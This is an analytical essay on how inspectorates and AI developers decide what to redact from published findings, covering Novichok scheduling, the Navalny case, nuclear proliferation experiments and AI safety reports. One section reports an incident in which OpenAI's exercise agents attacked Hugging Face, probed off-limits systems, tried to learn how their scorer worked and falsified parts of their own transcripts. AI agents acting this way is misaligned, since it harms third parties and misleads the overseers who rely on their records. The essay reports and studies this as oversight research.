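Declarations and inspections require chemicals to be identified more specifically. A government that works with a Schedule 1 chemical must tell the OPCW where the work takes place and what it plans each year, and it must admit inspectors. Laboratories that make only very small amounts for research or medicine are exempt. A laboratory director must know which compounds to report, and an inspector must know what to test for. Alastair Hay, a toxicologist who attended the 2019 conference, told Nature that the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals", The Wire reported.

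The same reasoning applies to sellers, because a company cannot refuse a suspicious order for a chemical it does not know is sensitive. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate their export controls, added the ingredients for Novichoks to its list. In 2002 the IAEA had cut anything resembling a "shopping list" from Iraq's declaration, but in this case governments deliberately published something similar.

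Treaty drafters may have to spell out in a rule the details that a published finding left out. The OPCW could report on the Salisbury poisoning without naming the agent, but governments could not place the agent under inspection without describing it. An AI agreement that banned a particular training method might raise a similar problem.

### How the listing came about

Guatemala was the first government to raise the idea of listing the chemicals, in April 2018. Russia called for it two weeks later, and Nebenzia said that countries with the necessary data should have acted long before. The OPCW's scientific advisers collected what information they could find. Costanzi and Koblentz note that the advisers' report never became public, although it reportedly found no peaceful use for the agents.

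The United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed listing two families of chemicals in October 2018. Russia proposed five groups of its own in November. The OPCW did not publish the details of the Russian proposal. They became public the next year, when the US Commerce Department asked chemical and pharmaceutical companies whether the proposed additions would affect their business, which it could hardly do without identifying the chemicals.

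In early 2019 the Executive Council approved the joint proposal and rejected Russia's, mainly because one of its five groups of chemicals did not seem to meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states. Russia dropped the disputed group in September, and on 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019) reports that no one asked to speak, a single fall of the gavel marked both decisions, and delegates applauded.

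The OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General in Response to the Adoption of Two Decisions* (2019) announced the addition of "families of chemicals and specific chemicals" but still named none of them. Fox News' *Nerve agent Novichok* reported that the organisation would not elaborate on Russia's role. In December the OPCW issued the text of the new entries, as it was required to, and they took effect in June 2020.

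### Listing a family or a single agent

An entry for a single agent gives its exact structure, while an entry for a family describes what its members have in common and how far they may differ. Kelle estimates that the joint proposal covers about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some further variations.

A broad entry is better for enforcement because a chemist cannot escape it by slightly changing a listed agent. It is also somewhat safer to publish. Readers still learn the general design, but they cannot learn from the entry alone which of the billions of chemicals it covers is the most toxic, which is the easiest to make, or which an attacker has used.

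Listing chemicals by broad family has drawbacks, however. Russia objected that the joint proposal might include chemicals of fairly low toxicity. Kelle adds that a trained chemist can work out whether a compound belongs to a family, but a customs officer or ministry official probably can't. A list of individual names would be easier for them to use, but it would also reveal more.

Russia proposed one of the new entries, which covers only one chemical. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that a state could develop close relatives of the chemical that the schedule did not cover, and they recommended listing its whole family. The entry gives an imitator an exact structure but leaves its relatives outside the inspection system.

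### Was it dangerous to publish?

The fear that had kept Novichoks out of the treaty in the 1990s seems to have played little part in the public debate of 2018 and 2019. The main objections recorded by Kelle and by Costanzi and Koblentz were about which chemicals to cover. In a statement carried by HSToday, the US government argued that listing would reduce the danger because strict verification would deter further development.

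This was partly because much of the harm from publication had already happened. About a decade earlier, a former chemist in the Soviet programme had published chemical structures in a book, and Nebenzia said that the formula of the Salisbury agent had been well known since 1998. Governments also disagreed about how useful such information was. A Russian defence ministry expert told the Executive Council that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make these agents, while Wilson thought it unlikely that anyone but a state could make and use them. Each claim suited the government behind it, since Russia wanted to widen the list of suspects and Britain wanted to narrow it.

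The listing still gave readers new information. McLeish wrote that accurate and reliable public information about Novichoks was limited, and published accounts of what they were did not agree. Governments officially confirmed which accounts to take seriously when they accepted some groups of chemicals and rejected another.

Kelle notes that the word "Novichok" does not appear in the Annex or in the OPCW's guidance on it. But American, Canadian and Dutch diplomats made the connection that the OPCW had avoided, saying publicly that the Salisbury agent belonged to one of the proposed families of chemicals. Anyone could then combine their statements with the published Annex and learn much of what the OPCW had classified in April 2018.

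Listing was probably still the right decision. Secrecy had kept these chemicals out of the inspection system for more than twenty years without stopping whoever attacked Skripal from getting them. The gain may have been modest, though. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that governments do not have to declare facilities they have already dismantled. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where former Soviet scientists say the agents originated.

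### The Navalny summary of 2020

In August 2020, about two months after the new entries took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a domestic flight. He was later moved to a hospital in Berlin, and Germany asked the OPCW for technical assistance. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2020) describes a narrower mission than the one to Salisbury. German officials limited the team to taking samples from Navalny and gave it no other information. Hospital staff collected blood and urine samples while the team watched, and two designated laboratories analysed them.

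The team had not received a German identification, so it could not have repeated one. But it also had no environmental samples to compare with the blood and urine.

In 2018 the OPCW could describe the chemical by confirming Britain's identification of it. In 2020 it referred to the public list instead. The 2020 summary states that Navalny had been exposed to a chemical that blocks an enzyme the nervous system needs. Traces of it in his body resembled chemicals in two of the entries added in 2019, but the chemical itself was not on the list. A specialist could learn considerably more about the agent's structure from this comparison than from either 2018 summary. The exact traces are identified in the classified report.

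It was also an existence disclosure, because readers learned from it that an unlisted relative of the listed chemicals could poison someone. This shows a would-be violator where the list has a gap, but governments also needed to know about the gap to close it. Kelle concludes from the case that no list, however long, will ever be complete.

Again a government used the word "Novichok", which the OPCW had left out. A German spokesman said the results confirmed an attack with an agent "from the Novichok group" and agreed with those of laboratories in Germany, Sweden and France, according to BreakingNews.ie's *Chemical watchdog confirms Navalny poisoned with Soviet era nerve agent*.

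The two cases differ in who could read the full report. Both 2018 summaries state that it was available to states parties. The 2020 summary does not include this statement, and the OPCW records that Germany asked it to share the summary with states parties. If Russia did not receive the full version, Germany could not give Britain's best answer from 2018, that the accused government could read everything.

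Privacy may have been one reason for caution. In a letter to Russia about a possible visit, the OPCW (2020) stressed that it had access to Navalny's medical records and samples through his consent. The German letter requesting the mission was easier to release because it contained no chemical structure, and the OPCW (2021) later declassified it.

Like the earlier reports, the Navalny report did not rule on Russia's compliance. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other governments used the treaty's clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Russia replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's view, did not answer them. When Kelle wrote in 2022, those governments seemed to have decided against further steps, such as demanding an inspection.

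## Whether published detail is enough to reproduce a capability

Russia and Britain disagreed over whether anyone but a state could make a Novichok. Their dispute was about how much written information helps someone who wants a weapon. Inspectors who delete technical detail from a finding assume that it would help considerably.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the early 1960s, American analysts used the phrase "Nth country" for whichever state might be next to acquire nuclear weapons. In spring 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing whether such a country could design a bomb without access to secrets. It assigned the work to two recent physics PhDs, David Pipkorn and David Dobson. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a private research group that obtains and publishes declassified documents,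 has posted what the American government has released about the project.

The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but they had to avoid classified information. The committee that supervised them accepted communication only in writing, because a raised eyebrow at a meeting might have accidentally revealed whether an idea was right.

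The laboratory had expected the work to take a year, but it took about three, with the physicists working part-time. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later. They learned whether it would have worked only after briefing the laboratory. Dobson recalled that James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima explosion. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aircraft or a truck.

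A real government might have been quicker than the physicists, who chose the harder of two basic types of bomb partly because they found it more appealing. Two reviewers of the project noted that a government might care more about fast results.

On the other hand, the physicists were unusually able. Frank put them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that any three physicists could have done the same. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory, and their report discusses possible security leaks both there and in published literature. Government reviewers deleted the substance of that discussion, so outsiders can't judge how much any leaks helped.

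The physicists mentioned two advantages they had over the scientists who built the first bomb at Los Alamos during the Second World War: twenty years of new literature on the relevant physics, and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. They were counting an existence disclosure as real help, though they did not estimate how much time it had saved them.

### What the government still withholds

Frank told his audiences that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: that the designers had used only public sources, and that they had succeeded. The Department of Energy has since released parts of two reports, but it still withholds the main conclusions and most of the design.

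The department also withholds the bibliography. Although every work in it was public, the selection would show an imitator which publications were worth his time, because successful bomb designers had read them. The National Security Archive's *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's* (2003) gives the bibliography as an example of heavy excision, hinting that withholding a list of public works looks absurd.

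The Archive accepts that weapon design information deserves special protection but thinks the reviewers probably went too far. It notes that they may have deleted the choice between the two types of bomb from one report, although they had left it in the other. This, like the IAEA's editing of its reports on Iran, suggests that reviewers don't always follow a firm rule.

### The argument from tacit knowledge

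In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the Edinburgh sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi seem to contradict the experiment. They argued that building nuclear weapons depends heavily on skills that exist only in people. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, much of that skill would die with them, and a later generation would partly have to reinvent the bomb. On this view, a published description conveys much less than it appears to.

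Their first kind of evidence comes from wartime Los Alamos. The basic idea of the bomb was in place by early 1943, and some physicists thought the rest would be easy (MacKenzie 1996, *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article). Robert Oppenheimer, who became the laboratory's director, had written in 1942 that three experienced people and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Less than three years after the laboratory was first planned, it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

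MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, who stressed the importance of judgement and experience. They cited a published account in which insiders said that documentation had never been exact enough to guarantee that a factory could reproduce a weapon. The sociologists acknowledged that some of this testimony came from people fighting a ban on nuclear testing, who had an interest in saying that written knowledge was not enough.

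The third kind of evidence is the most relevant to published findings, because it concerns countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design. Soviet scientists decided to copy it and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, later said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments they needed. Britain, which had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos, also tried to copy the bomb, but took five years and produced a different design.

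These comparisons are weaker than they look because a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only cause of the delays. Mackenzie and Spinardi note in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper summary of their argument, that producing plutonium in a country devastated by war took a massive effort. Britain had fewer resources than the United States, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. Fuchs's material also did help the Soviet team in one respect. Together with an official American history published in 1945, it gave them the confidence to pursue fewer approaches in parallel. An inspectorate's confirmation could save effort in the same way.

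MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons not to overstate their argument. Earlier programmes have shown newcomers roughly how hard the task is. Some of the necessary skill can come from civilian nuclear power or conventional weapons work. And someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. They also reported that the first nuclear tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which they treated as evidence against a strong version of their view.

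Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". This means some tacit knowledge could be written down but hasn't been. An inspector who interviews a programme's engineers about what went wrong and carefully records their answers may be the first person to write that knowledge down.

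### A design is not a device

The experiment and the sociologists' argument are compatible because they concern different stages of the work. The Livermore physicists had to produce a design on paper. They assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a testing bunker, and they never had to make a component or work out why one was faulty. MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is mostly about those later steps. They knew that students had drafted roughly feasible bomb designs from public documents, and did not think this refuted their argument.

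The physicists' report apparently had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device, and the physicists believed the device would be credible without a test. MacKenzie and Spinardi, however, would presumably expect the machine shop to run into trouble. Nobody built the bomb, so the experiment could not settle whether the report was detailed enough.

A published drawing supplies almost none of the main requirements for building a nuclear weapon. An appendix to the report named plutonium as the main expense and estimated that the plant to make it would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in a CIA journal, lists requirements that include nuclear material, several kinds of specialist, money, a place to test and institutions able to manage a large construction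 project.

A published weapon design is therefore most useful to a state that already has the material and the engineers. The same may be true of the Iraqi documents posted in 2006.

### A trial with novices

Language models might weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge because a model, unlike a document, can answer questions about a particular failure. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a Massachusetts laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

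Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were given objectives but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. On the main measure, completion of the three core tasks, 4 of 77 participants in the group with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

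This difference is far too small to show that the models hindered participants, and the trial was too small to rule out that they helped. The researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They later calculated that, because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. More of its members also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, chosen after the results were in, estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

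Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone may convey skills such as sterile technique better than text does, as MacKenzie and Spinardi would have predicted. But growing cells was expected to be hard for the same reason, and more than half of the internet group learned it without a teacher, so experts can evidently misjudge which skills need one.

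We can learn little from the trial about the models available in 2026. Participants started with models such as OpenAI's o3 and got access to GPT-5 only in August, for the last weeks. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability score, which is 147 for o3 and 158 for GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. This general score can't be converted into success in the lab. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate for frontier models, and mention newer biology systems that make fewer errors with genetic sequences and protocols. Their participants were also novices, and experts can more easily spot wrong answers and ask better questions.

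### From o1 to open reasoning models

Training an AI model doesn't require manual skill, so experience with weapons and laboratories may be a poor guide to how quickly an AI method spreads. One well-documented case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 averaged 74% on a difficult mathematics exam on which the company's earlier model GPT-4o had averaged 12%. It named the general method, large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) applied to the chain of reasoning, and reported that results kept improving as OpenAI used more computing for training or gave the model longer to think. A rival learned from this that such a gain was possible, which method worked and that more effort on that method would probably bring further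 gains. However, OpenAI did not describe the training problems, how it scored the model's attempts or how large the training run was.

OpenAI hid most of o1's reasoning. The announcement included a few full examples, but users would see only a summary written by the model. OpenAI's reasons included competitive advantage and the hope of monitoring unaltered reasoning for signs of manipulation. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing others from training their models on o1's reasoning. He disliked the decision because he could no longer see how the model had handled his requests. People who want to check a finding of treaty breach make much the same complaint when technical details are removed from it.

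*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on a coding benchmark, reports that the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared four months after o1-preview, the early version of o1. Meta's Llama-3-405B, the open model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4, came out more than a year after it. Two cases are too few to show that a method spreads faster than a capability that depends mainly on scale, especially since the industry had changed a great deal in between.

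Here, "open model" means a model with weights (the numbers learned in training) that anyone can download. Releasing the weights spreads the capability even to people who don't know how the developer trained the model.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent and broader estimate, dated 29 May 2026. Since January, the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's capability score. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

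The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also noted that some outside services testers use to run open models may make them perform worse, which would overstate the gap. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI put open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

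Even the longer estimates are short compared with the four or five years it took to copy the first atomic bomb. But they are averages for capabilities that many well-funded companies were openly competing to sell. If an agreement outlawed a method, fewer developers would work on it, and they would have to do so in secret. The lag could then be considerably longer, but these figures don't show by how much.

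### Four explanations for a short lag

For an inspectorate, the important question is what caused the lag to be so short. Several explanations fit a gap of four months.

- Existence disclosure. The announcement persuaded rivals that the capability was real and worth pursuing, and they worked out the method themselves. Withholding the method would then have bought only those months.
- Published method. Rivals followed a description in OpenAI's announcement or in the research literature. In this case, a vaguer announcement might have slowed them down.
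- Independent discovery. They were already working on the same idea and would have finished at about the same time if OpenAI had announced nothing.
- Copying of outputs. They used answers from the first model to train their own, a practice called distillation. Deleting passages from a document does nothing to prevent this, but restricting access to the model might.

Employees who change jobs could be a fifth, and would carry exactly the tacit knowledge that documents leave out.

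The dates can't distinguish between these explanations, because under each of them a second model would appear some months after the first. Dated laboratory records from before September 2024 would support independent discovery. Logs showing a rival's heavy use of the first model would support copying, and a close match in details found only in a publication would suggest that the rival had read it. The effect of merely knowing that something is possible is the hardest to establish, because it leaves no trace in the finished model.

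Several of these may be true at once. OpenAI's decision to hide the reasoning shows that it took copying seriously, but not that copying occurred or that hiding the reasoning prevented it. The final answers and summaries remained visible. In its April 2026 newsletter, Epoch AI was still asking whether open developers could compete with the leaders by means such as distillation.

Epoch AI's figures also measure model performance, and two models can reach the same score by different methods, so a four-month lag in capability doesn't prove that anyone reproduced a particular training method in four months.

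### Filling in a deleted passage

Removing details of a method from a document protects the method only while readers cannot reconstruct them. AI models may make reconstruction easier, and the trial by Hong and colleagues gives some indirect evidence about which gaps the models can fill. Participants started with an objective but no procedure, much like readers of a document whose instructions have been removed. They obtained usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a standard procedure. Assembling DNA required particular sequences and materials, which the models often got wrong.

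This suggests that in 2025, deleting a routine step gave little protection because a model could supply it, while deleting a specific and unusual choice still gave some. The result may not carry over to AI research. In biology, a wrong suggestion can waste days of lab work. An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of actions on its own, can write a guessed training step as code, run it on a small model and try another if it fails. Even a fairly unreliable agent might then fill a gap by trying repeatedly, provided that small experiments predict the results of large ones and that the agent can recognise success.

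Reproducing a paper from its full text is easier than reproducing it after key details have been removed, so an agent's success with the full text would not prove that removing details is useless. A fair test would give agents the complete paper, a copy without the key passage, or only a statement of the result. If agents did about as well without the passage as with the complete paper, removing it would have protected very little. If they also did well with only the statement, disclosing the result would have been enough to enable reproduction. The test would need repeating as agents improved, because published findings remain available to more capable agents.

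### Where AI methods resemble weapons and where they differ

AI developers still need computing power and skilled engineers, much as a weapons programme needs plutonium and experienced designers. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot, a Chinese company, used about 6 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026. Almost no individual could carry out that much computation. Large training runs also go wrong in ways that a paper may not describe, so engineers' experience probably matters in AI too. A published method would mostly help organisations that already have the computing power and the engineers.

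However, the amount of computing needed can fall quickly, unlike the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times the figure for Kimi K2.5. Moonshot may have had better methods, learned from other people's models, or both. An assurance that only a few companies have enough computing to use a published method might therefore soon be out of date.

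AI methods can also take less writing to convey than weapon designs. The Livermore physicists' bomb design needed detailed engineering drawings, and even those did not solve the manufacturing problems. An AI training method may fit in a paragraph, or even a sentence naming which known techniques to combine. That sentence could be most of what a team that already trains large models lacks. Publishing only a functional description protects a weapon design fairly well, but it could give away the whole idea behind an AI method.

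A state that reads a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which gives inspectors another chance to catch it. AI methods don't require a comparable controlled material. Governments restrict the export of some advanced chips, but those chips have many legitimate uses, and a developer that already owns them could start testing a forbidden method the same day it reads about it.

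## What AI developers and evaluators leave out of published safety reports

No treaty body has yet written a compliance finding about an AI system. The closest documents are the safety reports that AI developers publish about their own models, and outside reviews of them. These don't judge a state against an agreement, and the outside reviewers usually work at the developer's invitation. But developers and reviewers still have to decide what to leave out, and some of them tell readers what they removed and why.

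### Two reports on the same attack

In July 2026, about 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym, a set of cyberattack exercises, took part in a real attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report covered the whole episode. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on what the agents did and thought during one week. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

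| Subject | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Technical steps of the attack | Described at length | Described in less detail |
| Agents' messages | A short real one and an invented example | Many real ones |
| Instructions to the agents | Wording not printed | Summarised |
| Training of the main model | Its aims, and charts of some behaviour | Some context deleted, with a note |
| OpenAI's own response | Some missed signals admitted | Outside the agreed scope |

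Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had printed neither the prompt nor any code. Hugging Face, the victim, had published a shorter report in July that included lines of code and evidence from its own systems. Secrecy can't explain all of OpenAI's omissions, because its staff had already shown some of the agents' real messages at a security conference in August, and Wijk and colleagues printed many more on the day OpenAI's report appeared.

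OpenAI was surprisingly open about the attack itself, describing the software flaws that the agents had used. It had first reported the flaws to the software's maker and helped test the fixes, so the information had lost much of its value to an attacker, as a supplier's name does once the authorities have shut him down. The information could still help someone attack an unpatched copy of the software.

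OpenAI was much more guarded about its training methods, which a developer can't make harmless by repairing something. It said that the main model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its public models, and described the training by its goals, which included persistence and collaboration with other agents. One chart shows how often the model probed off-limits systems during "some part of training", but doesn't identify which part.

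The two reports also disagree about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions to the exercises. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers.

The reports also seem to conflict on a more serious point. OpenAI said it had observed no attempt to manipulate the agents' records that affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues studied transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them. The two reports may be referring to different logs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not address the difference. The transcripts are not public.

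These disagreements are mildly reassuring about the outsiders' independence. OpenAI had considerable power over their text and evidently did not use it to make their account match its own.

### What the investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and they spoke at some length with nine researchers. They could not question the main model, which OpenAI said it had also blocked its own researchers from accessing. They also could not search OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask for data and judge whether they had received enough.

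On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts. To check how complete the set was, they took a random sample of the agents' messages and tried to match each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. They could trace only 3 of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and they reported this gap in their draft. OpenAI then repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity, and invited them back to study a fuller set. With that set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them and believed they had found the agents behind six more.

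An inspectorate could use the same method, because it compares two sets of records and the result reveals nothing about how a model works. Its weakness in this case is that OpenAI supplied both sets, and the check would not have caught an agent missing from both.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI to read the material. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but acknowledged that they could not rule them out.

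### Who could delete, and how readers were told

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. It could remove any other non-public information from their report, whether or not it was dangerous. The two sides tried to agree on wording to describe each deletion. In a "redaction summary statement" on the first page, the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

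This statement is useful because the investigators could have changed it. If OpenAI had insisted on an important deletion and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe it, the investigators were supposed to say so in the statement. Readers would then have known that something was missing, though not what. The elected members of the Security Council had no such notice when they read Iraq's edited declaration in 2002.

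However, the statement covers only what mattered to the investigators' conclusions. A reader with a different question, such as how OpenAI trained the model, might consider a deletion important even though the investigators did not.

Notes in the text usually give intellectual property ("IP") as the reason for a deletion. For the same reason, OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. This fits its earlier decision to hide most of o1's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. The investigators paraphrased other passages in curly brackets and used angle brackets where they were unsure of the meaning.

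The system is careful, but the limit still kept some evidence from readers. The investigators left out one passage because it was not among the thirty and they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it. A second expert's opinion would probably be most useful for ambiguous passages like that one.

Some other deletions are stranger. Part of one agent's name was replaced with "[big]". The investigators say they may have rounded certain counts in a way they chose not to describe. In an appendix, they estimate that the records were missing 7.5% of the agents' running time. They add that this figure overstates the lost activity, but OpenAI deleted their reasons, so readers can't check the claim.

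OpenAI sent comments or deletions on four dates in August. Some of its comments concerned structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response. They disclosed that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders. These concerns influenced some of their decisions about drafting and deletions, though they stood by their conclusions. An inspectorate with a legal right of entry would have less reason for such concerns because it would not need an invitation.

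### What the scope left out

A notice about deletions does not cover subjects that the authors never examined. OpenAI chose the period for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The parties agreed to exclude how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how well it had investigated the incident and what it planned to change.

Wijk and colleagues also excluded how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. METR had earlier called for independent investigators to examine this after such incidents, including, according to The Decoder, whether misbehaviour could be traced to particular training runs. OpenAI studied that question itself and published its results, but Wijk and colleagues did not check them. If an agreement restricted training methods, this would be some of the most important evidence, and here only the developer supplied it.

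Much of what might embarrass OpenAI also fell outside the investigators' scope. To its credit, OpenAI published several of these facts itself. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised against stopping the test as unnecessary. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. It acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a quicker response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) shows that journalists easily found the admission.

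This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not use deletions to conceal its main failures. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the whole incident secret. The public also has only OpenAI's explanation of why its staff did not act on the warnings. A company can avoid embarrassment by limiting the scope of an outside investigation, even if nothing is deleted from the published report.

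### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has used a different arrangement, in which it writes a report, removes some passages and lets an outsider read the full version. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe, and judged this risk to be very low but not negligible.

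METR (2025) read drafts of the report with and without the deletions and obtained further non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It concluded that the deletions were "justified on balance" by the reasons Anthropic had given publicly, and that the public version accurately indicated the deletions.

METR was acting as a cleared reviewer. Its statement shows that someone outside Anthropic had read the missing passages and thought the stated reasons for removing them were good enough. If METR was careful, it also shows that the public text has no other, unmarked gaps. A reader who trusts METR therefore has much less reason to fear that Anthropic cut an admission that its models were dangerous.

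However, Anthropic also wrote the unredacted version. A reviewer who compares the two versions can find passages the company deleted, but not problems it never wrote down. METR's requests for more evidence reduce this risk, but the answers still came from Anthropic. The words "on balance" also suggest that there were considerations on the other side, and readers cannot tell from the verdict alone what they were or whether another reviewer would have weighed them the same way.

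METR said that Anthropic's deletions were justified, while Wijk and colleagues said that OpenAI's unmarked deletions were not important to their conclusions. Readers of a compliance finding would want to know both whether a deletion was justified and whether it was important to the conclusions. A justified deletion can still remove something important, such as a dangerous detail that is also the best proof of a breach, and an unimportant deletion can have no good reason behind it.

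METR (2026) continued these reviews, working from an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It published separate reviews of the versions dated 11 February and 3 March, with an appendix on the differences between the two reviews. Reviewing each version makes it harder for a company to get approval for one text and publish another.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument about the risk from models that automate AI research. It also draws on an earlier review, for which METR saw five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate wherever its conclusions relied on non-public evidence. This is probably more useful than a general verdict on the deletions, because a reader who doubts METR's judgement can set those conclusions aside and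 still use the others.

METR was less forthcoming about the deletions from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5. When someone asked about them online, Sato, one of METR's authors, said they covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of the deletions had affected the conclusions or tone, and that this kind of company review was reasonable for a document not intended as formal oversight. The list is three lines long and reveals nothing sensitive, so METR could easily have included it in the evaluation.

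### The written rules

OpenAI, Anthropic and METR negotiated these arrangements among themselves. Written rules also govern what developers may leave out, and these differ in which reasons they allow and what developers must do afterwards.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to publish certain safety documents. Developers may remove information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each deletion and justify it, as far as the reason for the deletion allows, and keep the deleted information for five years.

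Developers can sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. The code doesn't require them to mark or explain each omission in the public summary. But the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, receives the fuller report, and signatories must keep supporting records for ten years.

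STREAM, also from 2025, is a voluntary standard for reporting tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. It lists what a report should explain, including how the test was built, how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform well, and how people did on the same questions. A report can leave out details that are too hazardous to print, but it should give an explanation in their place. The standard does not require anyone to keep the full text. Its advantage is that readers can check a report against the list and notice omissions the developer has not marked.

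The public gets more explanation under California's rule than under the EU code, but a regulator gets more of the text under the code. An inspectorate could reasonably require both.

Five years may be too short for disputes like those over nuclear weapons, since the Tinner case and the IAEA's inquiry into Iran's alleged weapons work both lasted longer. Keeping a text also doesn't prove that nobody has altered it, though a developer could address this by publishing a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, when it makes the deletion.

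### Whether safety can be a pretext

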